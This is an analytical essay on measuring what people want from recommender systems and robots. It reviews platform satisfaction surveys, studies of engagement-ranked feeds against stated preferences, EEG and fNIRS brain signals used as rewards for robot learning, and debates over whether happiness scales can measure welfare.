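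Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose that satisfied occasional viewers answer 1.6% of the time and dissatisfied ones only 0.6% of the time. The platform still gets 100 answers from them, but 64 are now "satisfied". The weighted estimate for all viewers is then 72%, twelve points too high, and the platform can't detect the error from the answers. The improvement for TikTok's reluctant users has the same limitation, because the researchers could check predictions only against the answers of reluctant users who responded.

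The timing of a survey can exclude people too. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge. As a result, it never asks people who swipe away at once. Meta's random surveys avoided this problem by including skipped videos. Neither method stops people from tapping an answer just to get rid of the question, which Yu and colleagues name as a limitation of their own work.

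### What people engage with and what they want to see

Outside researchers have also compared what platforms show people with what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

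People rated the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a random engagement-ranked tweet above a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time for political tweets.

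The survey answers differed from what people's behaviour had suggested. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts per day than people with an engagement-ranked feed. Someone who looked only at usage would conclude that people much preferred the engagement-ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues also found that the engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents. The anger is a plausible reason why people disliked the political tweets, but these findings don't prove it.

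The researchers then simulated a third feed by taking each person's roughly 20 tweets and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

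Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more political content they agree with. But in the Facebook audit discussed by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, people's stated preferences did not show the feed's bias against friends of another race or religion. People may hold their political loyalties more deliberately than their racial or religious biases, in which case asking them to reflect will not remove those loyalties.

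The pool had only 20 tweets, half of them from the engagement-based ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed was much less hostile and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. A real platform would have to predict the ratings, so both the benefits and the harms would probably be smaller.

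In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used each person's answers to rank 19 values, such as tradition and caring, by importance to that person, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

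They compared these orderings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.302 between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 between people's own values and the values the algorithm amplified. The mismatch with the algorithm was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

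Yet the posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well. Replies fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.070. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts that provoke them, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. It reportedly gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers did not test this explanation causally. The evidence on replies is also thin, because replies made up 6.8% of engagement and the researchers had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people, which implies roughly 65 replies.

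Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* is too broad in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, given the results for likes and reposts. If likes already fit people's values, a platform could close part of the gap without surveys by giving likes more weight and replies less. X may have done something similar. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X no longer favours replies as it did, and that giving more weight to predicted replies to friends had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

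The remedy uses only behaviour, which defenders of choice data could take as support, but the researchers had to ask people about their values to find out which behaviour fitted them. Values are also an imperfect guide to which posts people want to see. Someone who cares about nature may want to read about an oil spill, and someone who values tolerance may want to hear from people who don't. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become "value echo chambers".

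People can also set the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed with controls for how much weight each value gets. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds fitted users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. But on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust such controls unprompted, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, compared with 35% who left it on when it was on by default. A person's settings can therefore reflect the default as much as their preferences.

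### Checking the answers against behaviour

Platforms often judge a survey by how well it agrees with behaviour. Li and colleagues, for instance, found that people who answered "dissatisfied" had also engaged less with the video than they usually did, and treat this as evidence that the survey is valid. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues could not use ratings to check whether their model put each person's videos in the right order, because too few people had rated several videos. They instead used likes, shares and favourites in place of satisfaction, and reports and dislikes in place of complaints.

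Some agreement between survey answers and behaviour is reassuring, because answers unrelated to anything people do might well be random. But platforms run surveys because behaviour may be misleading, so they cannot also use behaviour to judge whether the answers are right. Suppose answers to one question agree with watch time on 95 videos out of 100, and answers to another agree on 70. A platform that selects for agreement will pick the first question, although its answers could correct at most five mistakes, while answers to the second could correct or introduce as many as 30.

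The same problem can arise when platforms choose the wording. Workshop participants said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. Several platforms had tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Answers to such a question can help justify a policy the platform already favours, but they are weak independent evidence that users agree with it.

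Bakhshi and colleagues judged their survey by whether people returned to the platform rather than by immediate engagement, but returning is also a kind of behaviour. A platform that keeps only the questions that predict returns will discard any question that identifies people who keep coming back and wish they didn't, and it has a commercial reason not to notice this loss.

Waiting longer would make returns a better test, since people may eventually leave a feed that wastes their time. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group by three months. When Facebook removed some quality measures from one group's ranking, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Tests lasting one or two weeks, like those of EASQ and the question about returning, would have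 been too short to show either reversal, and even two years is not long enough for some habits to end.

Platforms could survey people about whether a new ranking improves their lives overall. Even if these surveys measure welfare, the effects are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A platform would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to evaluate a major change to its feed, it found no difference in general wellbeing. The workshop participants had more success with narrow questions, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted contact from strangers.

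A more direct test would focus on videos where survey answers and behaviour conflict. A platform could build one feed that promotes videos people tend to finish but call unsatisfying, and another that demotes them. It could give each user both feeds for two weeks, in random order, and then let them choose one for the next month. Even people who distrust surveys could treat that choice as evidence.

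## How brain and body signals become rewards, and how noisy they are

Platforms collect few survey answers because people have to stop what they are doing to answer. A sensor can record a response to every event without interrupting anyone, and robotics researchers have tried for years to turn such recordings into rewards. Many use the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in scalp voltage after someone notices an error.

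### From a robot's mistake to a reward

Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, programmed a small humanoid robot to make mistakes in front of people. A white square appeared on the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. The robot then turned its head towards the square or, on about a third of the trials, in a wrong direction. Meanwhile, an electroencephalography (EEG) cap used electrodes to record the voltage on the participant's scalp 1,000 times a second.

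The raw recording also contains blinks, muscle activity and electrical interference from the mains. Ehrlich and Cheng filtered out changes slower than 1 cycle per second or faster than 20, corrected for eye movements, and cut the recording into windows timed from the start of each head turn. When they averaged many windows, wrong turns produced a different wave from correct ones, and the two differed most about a quarter of a second after the head began to move. The difference is hard to see in a single window. Even at its clearest, it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in voltage at an electrode on top of the head.

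A decoder therefore has to combine many weak signals. Ehrlich and Cheng averaged the voltage at each of 27 electrodes in each of nine overlapping 0.1-second intervals, which gave them 243 numbers per window. They weighted these numbers so that the sum separated wrong turns from right ones as well as possible. They fitted a decoder to each of 11 people, and on average it classified 69.0% of the turns correctly. Accuracy was 90.6% in an otherwise identical task where a cursor on a screen moved instead of the robot's head.

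Many decoders report a probability, p, that the person perceived an error. A designer can turn this into a reward of 1 − p or 0.5 − p, multiply it by a weight, w, and add it to whatever reward the robot gets for doing its task. With the second formula, the total is

reward = task reward + w × (0.5 − p)

Suppose w is 0.3, and the decoder gives a p of 0.9 after one movement and 0.2 after another. The robot's reward is −0.12 for the first movement and 0.09 for the second. With 1 − p, the rewards would be 0.03 and 0.24. The gap is 0.21 either way, but with 1 − p the robot gets some reward even for a likely error. If every attempt lasts a fixed number of steps, this doesn't change which behaviour scores best. If an attempt ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, the robot can get more reward under 1 − p by taking longer to finish.

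### Learning while people watch

A robotics group in Bremen showed in 2017 that a robot could learn from live ErrPs without any other reward. Participants made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm had to learn whether to move left, right or forward in response to each. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no ErrP after a movement, and 0 otherwise.

In a simulated version with seven people, the decoders had a balanced accuracy of 91%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors that the decoder catches and the share of correct actions that it recognizes as correct. Ordinary accuracy can mislead, because if the robot errs 10% of the time, a decoder that never reports an error is right 90% of the time. The robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. With a real arm, balanced accuracy was 90% but ranged from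 73% to 98% between people.

The group had noticed that the two kinds of decoder error do different amounts of damage. A false alarm withholds the reward for a correct movement, whereas a missed error rewards a wrong one. They therefore had the decoder check two overlapping time windows after each movement, and rewarded the robot only if the decoder found no error in either. In the test with the real arm, the robot made more mistakes with the people whose ErrPs the decoder missed more often.

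These were good conditions for a decoder. Each movement was plainly right or wrong, and each person had already watched the robot for four sets of 90 trials to calibrate the decoder. The robot also had only three movements to choose from, and for most participants it first practiced briefly on perfect simulated feedback.

### Does a heavier weight help?

Two later studies from Korea University tried ErrPs on a harder problem. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used the 1 − p formula to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it across a table without hitting other objects. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used 0.5 − p in a similar task and trained the arm for longer. Both teams used recordings from 12 people and tested the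 decoder on each person after training it on the others.

The basic task reward in both studies was "sparse", meaning the arm got a reward only when it succeeded and a penalty when it hit an obstacle. An arm that moves at random almost never succeeds, so it gets little guidance. The 1 − p study also included a hand-designed "dense" reward for staying close to an ideal path.

| Formula | Reward | Success rate | Standard deviation |
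|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | Sparse only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 − p | Sparse plus ErrP | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 − p | Dense | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 − p | Sparse only | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 − p | Sparse plus ErrP, weight 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 − p | Sparse plus ErrP, weight 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 − p | Sparse plus ErrP, weight 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The figures for 1 − p come from the last third of training. Because a success rate can only lie between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.39 around an average of 0.39 means that the arm learned the task well in some runs and hardly at all in others. This variation makes the apparent improvement over the sparse reward less clear, though Kim, Shin and Lee describe the result as comparable to that of the dense reward.

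The same problem affects the comparison of weights. With 0.5 − p, a weight of 0.3 raised the success rate from 0.22 to 0.37. If each figure is the average of five independent training runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, so the improvement could easily be luck. If each is the average of 60 runs (12 people, five runs per person), the standard error is about 0.08 and the improvement is borderline.

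The two studies also support different weights for the ErrP. In the 1 − p study, Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. In the 0.5 − p study, the success rate had already fallen below the sparse baseline at a weight of 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, since the arm also had the fewest collisions at that weight. It averaged 1.86 collisions, compared with 2.54 for the sparse reward, but the standard deviations were about 15 and 9, so the difference is very weak evidence of caution. The tasks, formulas and lengths of training all differed, so a designer could not expect a weight from either study to work elsewhere.

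### What replayed recordings can show

Both studies replayed recordings from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, in which participants saw a robot's head or a cursor move the wrong way. The participants never saw the arm, the can or the cereal box.

The meaning of the results therefore depends on how the researchers matched old recordings to new movements, and neither paper gives a rule for this. In the 1 − p study, Kim and colleagues write that they fed "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder, where an epoch is one window of the recording. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the same description. In the 0.5 − p study, Kim and colleagues write that they streamed the windows through the decoder one after another.

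Perhaps the software replayed a recorded brain response to an error whenever the arm did something bad, such as moving close to the bottle. If so, a programmer decided what counted as bad, and the brain data only added realistic noise to that judgement. The experiment would then show how much decoder noise a learning robot can tolerate.

The other possibility is that the software played the recordings in order, whatever the arm was doing. The added reward would then contain no information about the arm's behaviour, so any improvement would have to come from a side effect, such as a change in the overall level of reward. The researchers could have checked this by training some arms on shuffled recordings, but neither study reports doing so. If the shuffled recordings had worked just as well, the ErrPs would not have been guiding the arm.

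On either reading, the results cannot show what people want from a robot arm. Kim, Shin and Lee motivate their work with the idea that people like a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, even if it takes longer. That may well be true, but the training didn't use anyone's brain response to a robot passing close to a bottle.

In the original recordings, a green or red frame appeared around the square a third of a second after the robot's head began to turn, showing whether the turn was correct. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoder used only the first 0.6 seconds of each window, whereas Kim, Shin and Lee used two-second windows, which include the response to the frame. Their decoders were typically right 70% to 90% of the time. Part of that accuracy may come from people's reactions to the frame, a signal that a robot in a kitchen would not provide.

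Replay was an understandable choice because training takes so many steps. If each step used a separate two-second window, someone would have to watch for 83 hours to complete a single 150,000-step run in the 1 − p study. Overlapping windows would shorten this, but volunteers would still have to watch for a long time.

Decoders also transfer poorly from one situation to another. When Ehrlich and Cheng trained a decoder on the cursor and tested it on the robot's head, overall accuracy was 68.3%, about the same as before. But the decoder detected only 34.9% of the robot's errors, and overall accuracy held up mainly because it labeled most of the correct turns as correct. They advise recalibrating a decoder before reusing it in a new task, even though their two tasks differed only in what moved.

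### When most alarms are false

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 movements, of which 100 are errors, and the decoder correctly classifies 80% of the errors and 80% of the correct movements. It flags 80 of the errors but also 180 of the 900 correct movements. Only 80 of the 260 flags, or about 31%, mark real errors.

Experiments can hide this problem because researchers often raise the error rate to record enough errors. Ehrlich and Cheng's robot erred on about 35% of trials. A robot in training makes fewer errors as it improves, which makes the problem worse. The table shows the share of flags that mark real errors, for decoders that are equally accurate on correct and mistaken movements.

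| Decoder accuracy | 35% errors | 10% errors | 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 55% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 68% | 31% | 8% |
| 91% | 84% | 53% | 17% |

Suppose a robot errs 2% of the time and a decoder is 80% accurate at judging whether it has erred. More than nine in ten of the decoder's error flags will then be false alarms, so a robot that stopped and apologised at every flag would infuriate its users.

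A robot that learns from average rewards copes better with random decoder mistakes. They slow its learning but don't change which movement it ends up choosing, as long as it can try each movement many times. Suppose it receives 1 for each unflagged movement and 0 for each flagged one. With a decoder that is right 80% of the time, a correct movement earns 0.8 on average and an error earns 0.2, however rare errors are. The gap between them is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect decoder. With a 69% decoder, the gap shrinks to 0.38.

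Repetition does not help if the mistakes follow a pattern. If people respond to any sudden movement, including correct ones, the robot will learn to avoid sudden movements, and further recordings will only reinforce the error. Clicks made out of habit have the same weakness. A designer who wants to use ErrPs should find out which correct actions trigger false alarms, as well as how many do.

### What an ErrP leaves out

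An ErrP shows that someone noticed something wrong or unexpected, but not how bad the error was. In Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, the robot's head and the cursor made the same mistake, but the cursor produced a much clearer response, probably because it was simpler to look at. The strength of a response can therefore depend on how visible an error is, and a robot that tips over a full glass behind someone's back might produce no response.

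A reward based on p can be mistaken for a measure of how serious an error is. Kim, Shin and Lee present 1 − p as a continuous signal that preserves more of the information in the brain data than a yes-or-no answer would, but it reflects only the decoder's estimate of how likely an error is. If p were 0.95 for a spoon in the wrong drawer and 0.6 for a knife left near a child, the robot would receive a lower reward for the spoon. To weigh errors by their seriousness, the designers need another source of information, such as a rating or a list of things the robot must never do.

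An ErrP also doesn't show whom the error was bad for, or whose fault it was. Someone may notice a robot waiter bring the wrong soup to the next table and not mind. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors*, Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng (2022) studied people who shared a task with a machine, where ambiguous events can evoke ErrPs. They decode whom the person holds responsible as a separate step. A robot that skips this step could be penalized when its user presses the wrong button.

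Finally, people can notice an error only if they have some idea of what should have happened. A user who wrongly believes the robot should turn left may produce an ErrP when it correctly turns right. A user who reads a false but plausible answer from a chatbot will probably produce none. Ehrlich and Cheng left open whether their results extend to actions that are not simply right or wrong, such as a correct action at an awkward moment or one that people would disagree about.

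Much of the information preference learners need is of that kind. A viewer who regrets watching two hours of videos may not have noticed a mistake at any particular second, so there may be no ErrP to record.

### Predicting the brain's response

If live recordings are too slow to collect, a designer can record people once and train a network to predict their responses. The network then serves as a reward model like the ones chatbot developers use, except that its training labels come from electrode recordings.

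Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, did this for driving. They put 32 people in a virtual-reality simulator and used EEG recordings from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. Participants followed another car, which braked without warning every few seconds. The braking produced a P3, a rise in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. The P3 was substantially larger when participants had to brake themselves than when an automatic system braked for them.

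The researchers then trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether the P3 would be large or small. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They subtracted its prediction from the reward of a simulated self-driving car, so the car lost points in situations predicted to produce a large P3. The car also lost 100 points for each collision and earned rewards for moving and for keeping a sensible distance.

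| Training method | Score, sudden braking | Score, left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Task reward plus people's comparisons of clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Task reward plus predicted P3 | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance covered with a penalty for collisions. In the braking test, the predicted P3 was a large improvement on the task reward alone. Its 13-point advantage over people's comparisons is much less certain, because Zhuang and colleagues trained each method five times and the difference has a standard error of about 22 points.

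Three people made the comparisons, judging 2,000 pairs of two-second clips in about ten hours. That work is tedious, which is a fair reason to look for alternatives. But the judges said which clip they preferred, whereas a P3 is a response to surprise and effort. A driver concentrating hard on a mountain road for fun could produce the same response as one who is frightened. The network is probably best understood as a hazard detector trained on drivers' brain signals. Hazards are bad for a car that is meant to avoid collisions, so the penalty worked, but the researchers themselves decided that a large P3 should count against the car. They also note that the network works only for the kind of scene it was trained on.

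### Blood flow and facial expressions

EEG is fast but sensitive to movement. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain and measures changes in blood flow. It is less sensitive to movement, but blood flow lags behind the event by about five to seven seconds, so a robot may make several more moves before the response to the first one appears.

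Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, took neural recordings from 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. They then trained decoders to tell from the recordings whether the robot or game character was performing well. When the training data included other recordings from the same people, the decoders' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for chance.

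Decoders did much worse on people they had never seen. Their F1 scores for two-way classification ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, so several were below chance. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. Santaniello and colleagues report this as a gain of nearly 17%, along with a 41% gain when the decoder classified performance as good, mediocre or terrible. Both percentages are relative to very low starting scores, and the two-way scores were still close to chance after the further training.

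Decoders trained on one person's data and tested on other data from the same person reached 0.79, but that figure may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of five to seven seconds that started only a second or two apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If they split the windows into training and test sets at random, the decoders were trained on near-copies of some test windows.

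The labels in this study recorded how well the game character was doing, and the researchers did not ask participants what they thought of its performance. A decoder could therefore succeed by detecting boredom, effort or the excitement of a crash. Some participants called watching the games boring, which the researchers suggest may have weakened the signal. The researchers did not train a robot with the recordings, but *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) addresses that problem.

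Faces are much easier to record, since a camera is enough. In 2020, Yuchen Cui and others introduced EMPATHIC, a method that first trains a network to relate people's facial reactions to how well a machine is doing, then uses new reactions to improve the machine. Santaniello and colleagues object that some systems based on expressions and gestures require people to adjust their reactions deliberately. A person who frowns on purpose to correct a robot is stating an evaluation, and could do so more reliably by pressing a button.

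### Brain signals and language models

Researchers have also begun to connect these signals to the models behind chatbots and image generators. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training such models directly on human brain data. In a more modest study, *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to decide whether a model should redo an image, aiming mainly to help people whose illness makes it hard to speak or type.

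Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 computer-generated images alongside the prompts that produced them, and pressed a button to show whether they were satisfied. They rated each image twice, and the researchers dropped images whose two ratings differed. The best decoder could tell satisfied from unsatisfied with 80.7% accuracy, using the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. Dropping the inconsistent ratings made decoding easier than it would be with real users, who will often be unsure.

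In the second part of the study, whenever the decoder classified the viewer as dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and a new image appeared. This could happen up to five times. The developers' original models stayed the same, so the method steered them without training them. The share of images that viewers said they were satisfied with rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o's image generator and from 3% to 28% for the older Stable Diffusion XL.

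The study didn't test having the model rewrite prompts without EEG, so we can't tell how much the brain signal contributed. Suppose rewriting did nothing, so that each new image was as likely to satisfy the viewer as the first, and the decoder was right 80% of the time. By a rough calculation, keeping only the images the decoder approved would raise the share that satisfied the viewer from 65% to about 88% for GPT-4o, but only from 3% to about 10% for Stable Diffusion XL. The decoder alone could therefore explain most of the improvement with GPT-4o. With Stable Diffusion XL, the rewriting probably accounted for much of the improvement, and might have helped even without EEG.

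It is also unclear how the system would work for its intended users, because the researchers trained the decoder on EEG windows timed by a button press, and someone who cannot press a button cannot provide that timing. The researchers had also asked the volunteers to judge each image, so the EEG contained a judgment that the volunteers were about to report. Decoding that judgment could still be very valuable for someone who cannot move or speak, but everyone else can report it with the button and avoid the decoder's error rate of about one in five.

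## Whether the signals measure welfare

If a brain decoder never made mistakes and every user answered every survey honestly, a designer would know how satisfied people said they were and how their brains responded to each video. The designer still wouldn't know whether a system that acted on this information would make people's lives go better. That depends partly on facts about people and partly on which theory of welfare is right.

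### Would people choose what makes them happier?

For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Participants read short scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but allows only six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The rest answered only one question, so the researchers could check whether answering one influenced the answer to the other.

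Predicted happiness and predicted choice agreed 83% of the time, and most of the conflicts followed a pattern. Among Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23% thought the extra sleep would make them happier but would take the money, while 1% said the reverse. Participants favoured money more when choosing than when predicting happiness in all seven scenarios that set it against something else. The gap was largest for careers. Of the students who expected a difference, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose a more practical career, while 3% said the reverse. When the options were an apple and an orange, 5% of answers conflicted.

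To find out what people were giving up happiness for, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Of these, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status did most to explain choices. The students' own happiness still mattered far more than any of them. It alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. In the career scenario, however, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

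The students made hypothetical choices and predicted their own happiness, so the study can't show whether they would have been happier with more sleep. Some of the conflict also came from asking the same people both questions. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two methods, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 points when different people did. Still, only 7% of the students said that any conflicts in their own answers were mistakes.

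Desire theorists and hedonists would interpret these conflicts in opposite ways. The students want purpose and status as well as happiness, so a desire theorist would say that even a perfect measure of happiness misses part of what is good for them, and that a system that steered them towards the happier career could make them worse off. A hedonist would say that the practical career makes them worse off if it makes them less happy, and that their choices are therefore a poor guide to their welfare. The hedonist need not call every such choice a mistake, because a student who takes a dull job to support a parent may be knowingly giving up some welfare for the parent's sake.

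More surveys of this kind would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept all the numbers. But designers who treat happiness answers only as evidence about preferences can use the numbers, which suggest that the answers predict choices between snacks well and choices between careers much less well.

### Equal steps on a happiness scale

Survey answers rank feelings but don't show how far apart they are, and an average depends on those distances. If 100 people try each of two feeds and say how happy they are, their answers may not show which feed makes people happier on average.

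| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| "Not too happy" | 0 | 40 |
| "Pretty happy" | 100 | 0 |
| "Very happy" | 0 | 60 |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 2 and 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 2.5 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Feed B scores higher with the usual numbers, but Feed A may score higher if the numbers place "pretty happy" closer to "very happy" than to "not too happy". Both sets of numbers keep the answers in the right order, and the answers alone cannot show which set is correct.

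Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects happiness research in general. They set out the conditions under which survey answers can show, without further assumptions, which of two groups is happier on average, and conclude that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. The data did not meet them in any of the nine prominent research areas they examined. The conditions are strict partly because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Feed B's users could give more "very happy" answers than Feed A's, and no more "not too happy" ones, yet be less happy on average, if its "very happy" users were only just above the threshold and Feed A's were ecstatic. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but Bond and Lang show that stretching the scale can reverse the resulting ranking unless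 the two groups have exactly the same spread.

A designer could compare medians instead, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. Feed B has the higher median, but only because the median doesn't depend on how miserable the other 40 people are.

*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that the practical question is how close the steps are to equal. To measure this, Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then place the points of the scale along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. They scored the spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17, compared with about 0.3 for random placement, so people's steps were more even than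 chance but clearly not equal. In the example above, Feed A overtakes Feed B once "pretty happy" counts for more than 2.2, which is a score of 0.20, so Feed B would narrowly keep its lead if people used the two scales alike.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% could change sign under plausible assumptions about the spacing between points on the wellbeing scale, and about 60% could if any spacing that kept the order was allowed. Comparisons between the sizes of effects were even more sensitive to spacing. Plausible changes greatly altered the estimate of how much income would make up for unemployment, for example. This is a problem for preference learners because they often have to compare sizes, such as when deciding whether a small gain on most evenings is worth an occasional bad one.

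Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction scores predict what people do next, using surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 years or more. People who gave their home, partner or job a low score were more likely to leave it within about a year, and people who gave their health a low score were more likely to go into hospital. The relationship was close to a straight line, even when the researchers compared people only with themselves in other years. In nine of twelve comparisons, one satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status, though often by a small margin.

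These results are strong evidence that people don't pick the numbers arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that each step between numbers represents an equal difference in feeling. A straight-line relationship between scores and departures implies equal steps only if each extra unit of unhappiness raises the chance of leaving by the same amount. People might instead put up with mild unhappiness and leave quickly once it becomes severe, in which case a straight line would mean the steps were unequal.

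### One person's answers over time

Comparing one person's ratings doesn't require a 6 to mean the same thing for different people, but it does require that the person use the scale the same way over time. Averaging the ratings also depends on the relative sizes of the steps on the scale, for example when a system compares one evening rated 3 and another rated 9 with two evenings rated 5.

Prati and Senik (2024), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that when someone gives the same score two years running, either their satisfaction has stayed the same or they have changed how they use the scale. They try to tell which by also asking people how satisfied they used to be. In a later version of the paper, Prati and Senik (2026) used this method to correct American survey data and found that wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. If they are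 right, the flat happiness figures that Mazeika and colleagues used to argue that choices and wellbeing diverge are partly a result of people changing how they use the scale.

*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) also warns that people may use qualitatively different scales from one survey to the next. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found in British data that unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people used the scale.

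Someone who tries two feeds in alternate weeks is unlikely to change how they use a rating scale that much. A system that compares one person's answers over a few weeks is therefore less exposed to these problems than a study that compares countries or decades. A coaching system that follows someone through a divorce or a new career is less protected from them. Either system could ask "Which month was better?", which doesn't require a scale, but the answer would depend on the person's memory.

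### During the evening and afterwards

Memories of happiness are biased. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, by Prati and Senik, used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries to compare how satisfied people remembered being with what they had said at the time. On average, people understated their past happiness and so overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people exaggerated how much things had got better, while unhappy people exaggerated how much they had got worse.

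Memory can also lead people to choose more pain. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and others, 32 men held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In a second trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water warmed by about one degree. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman proposed that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted.

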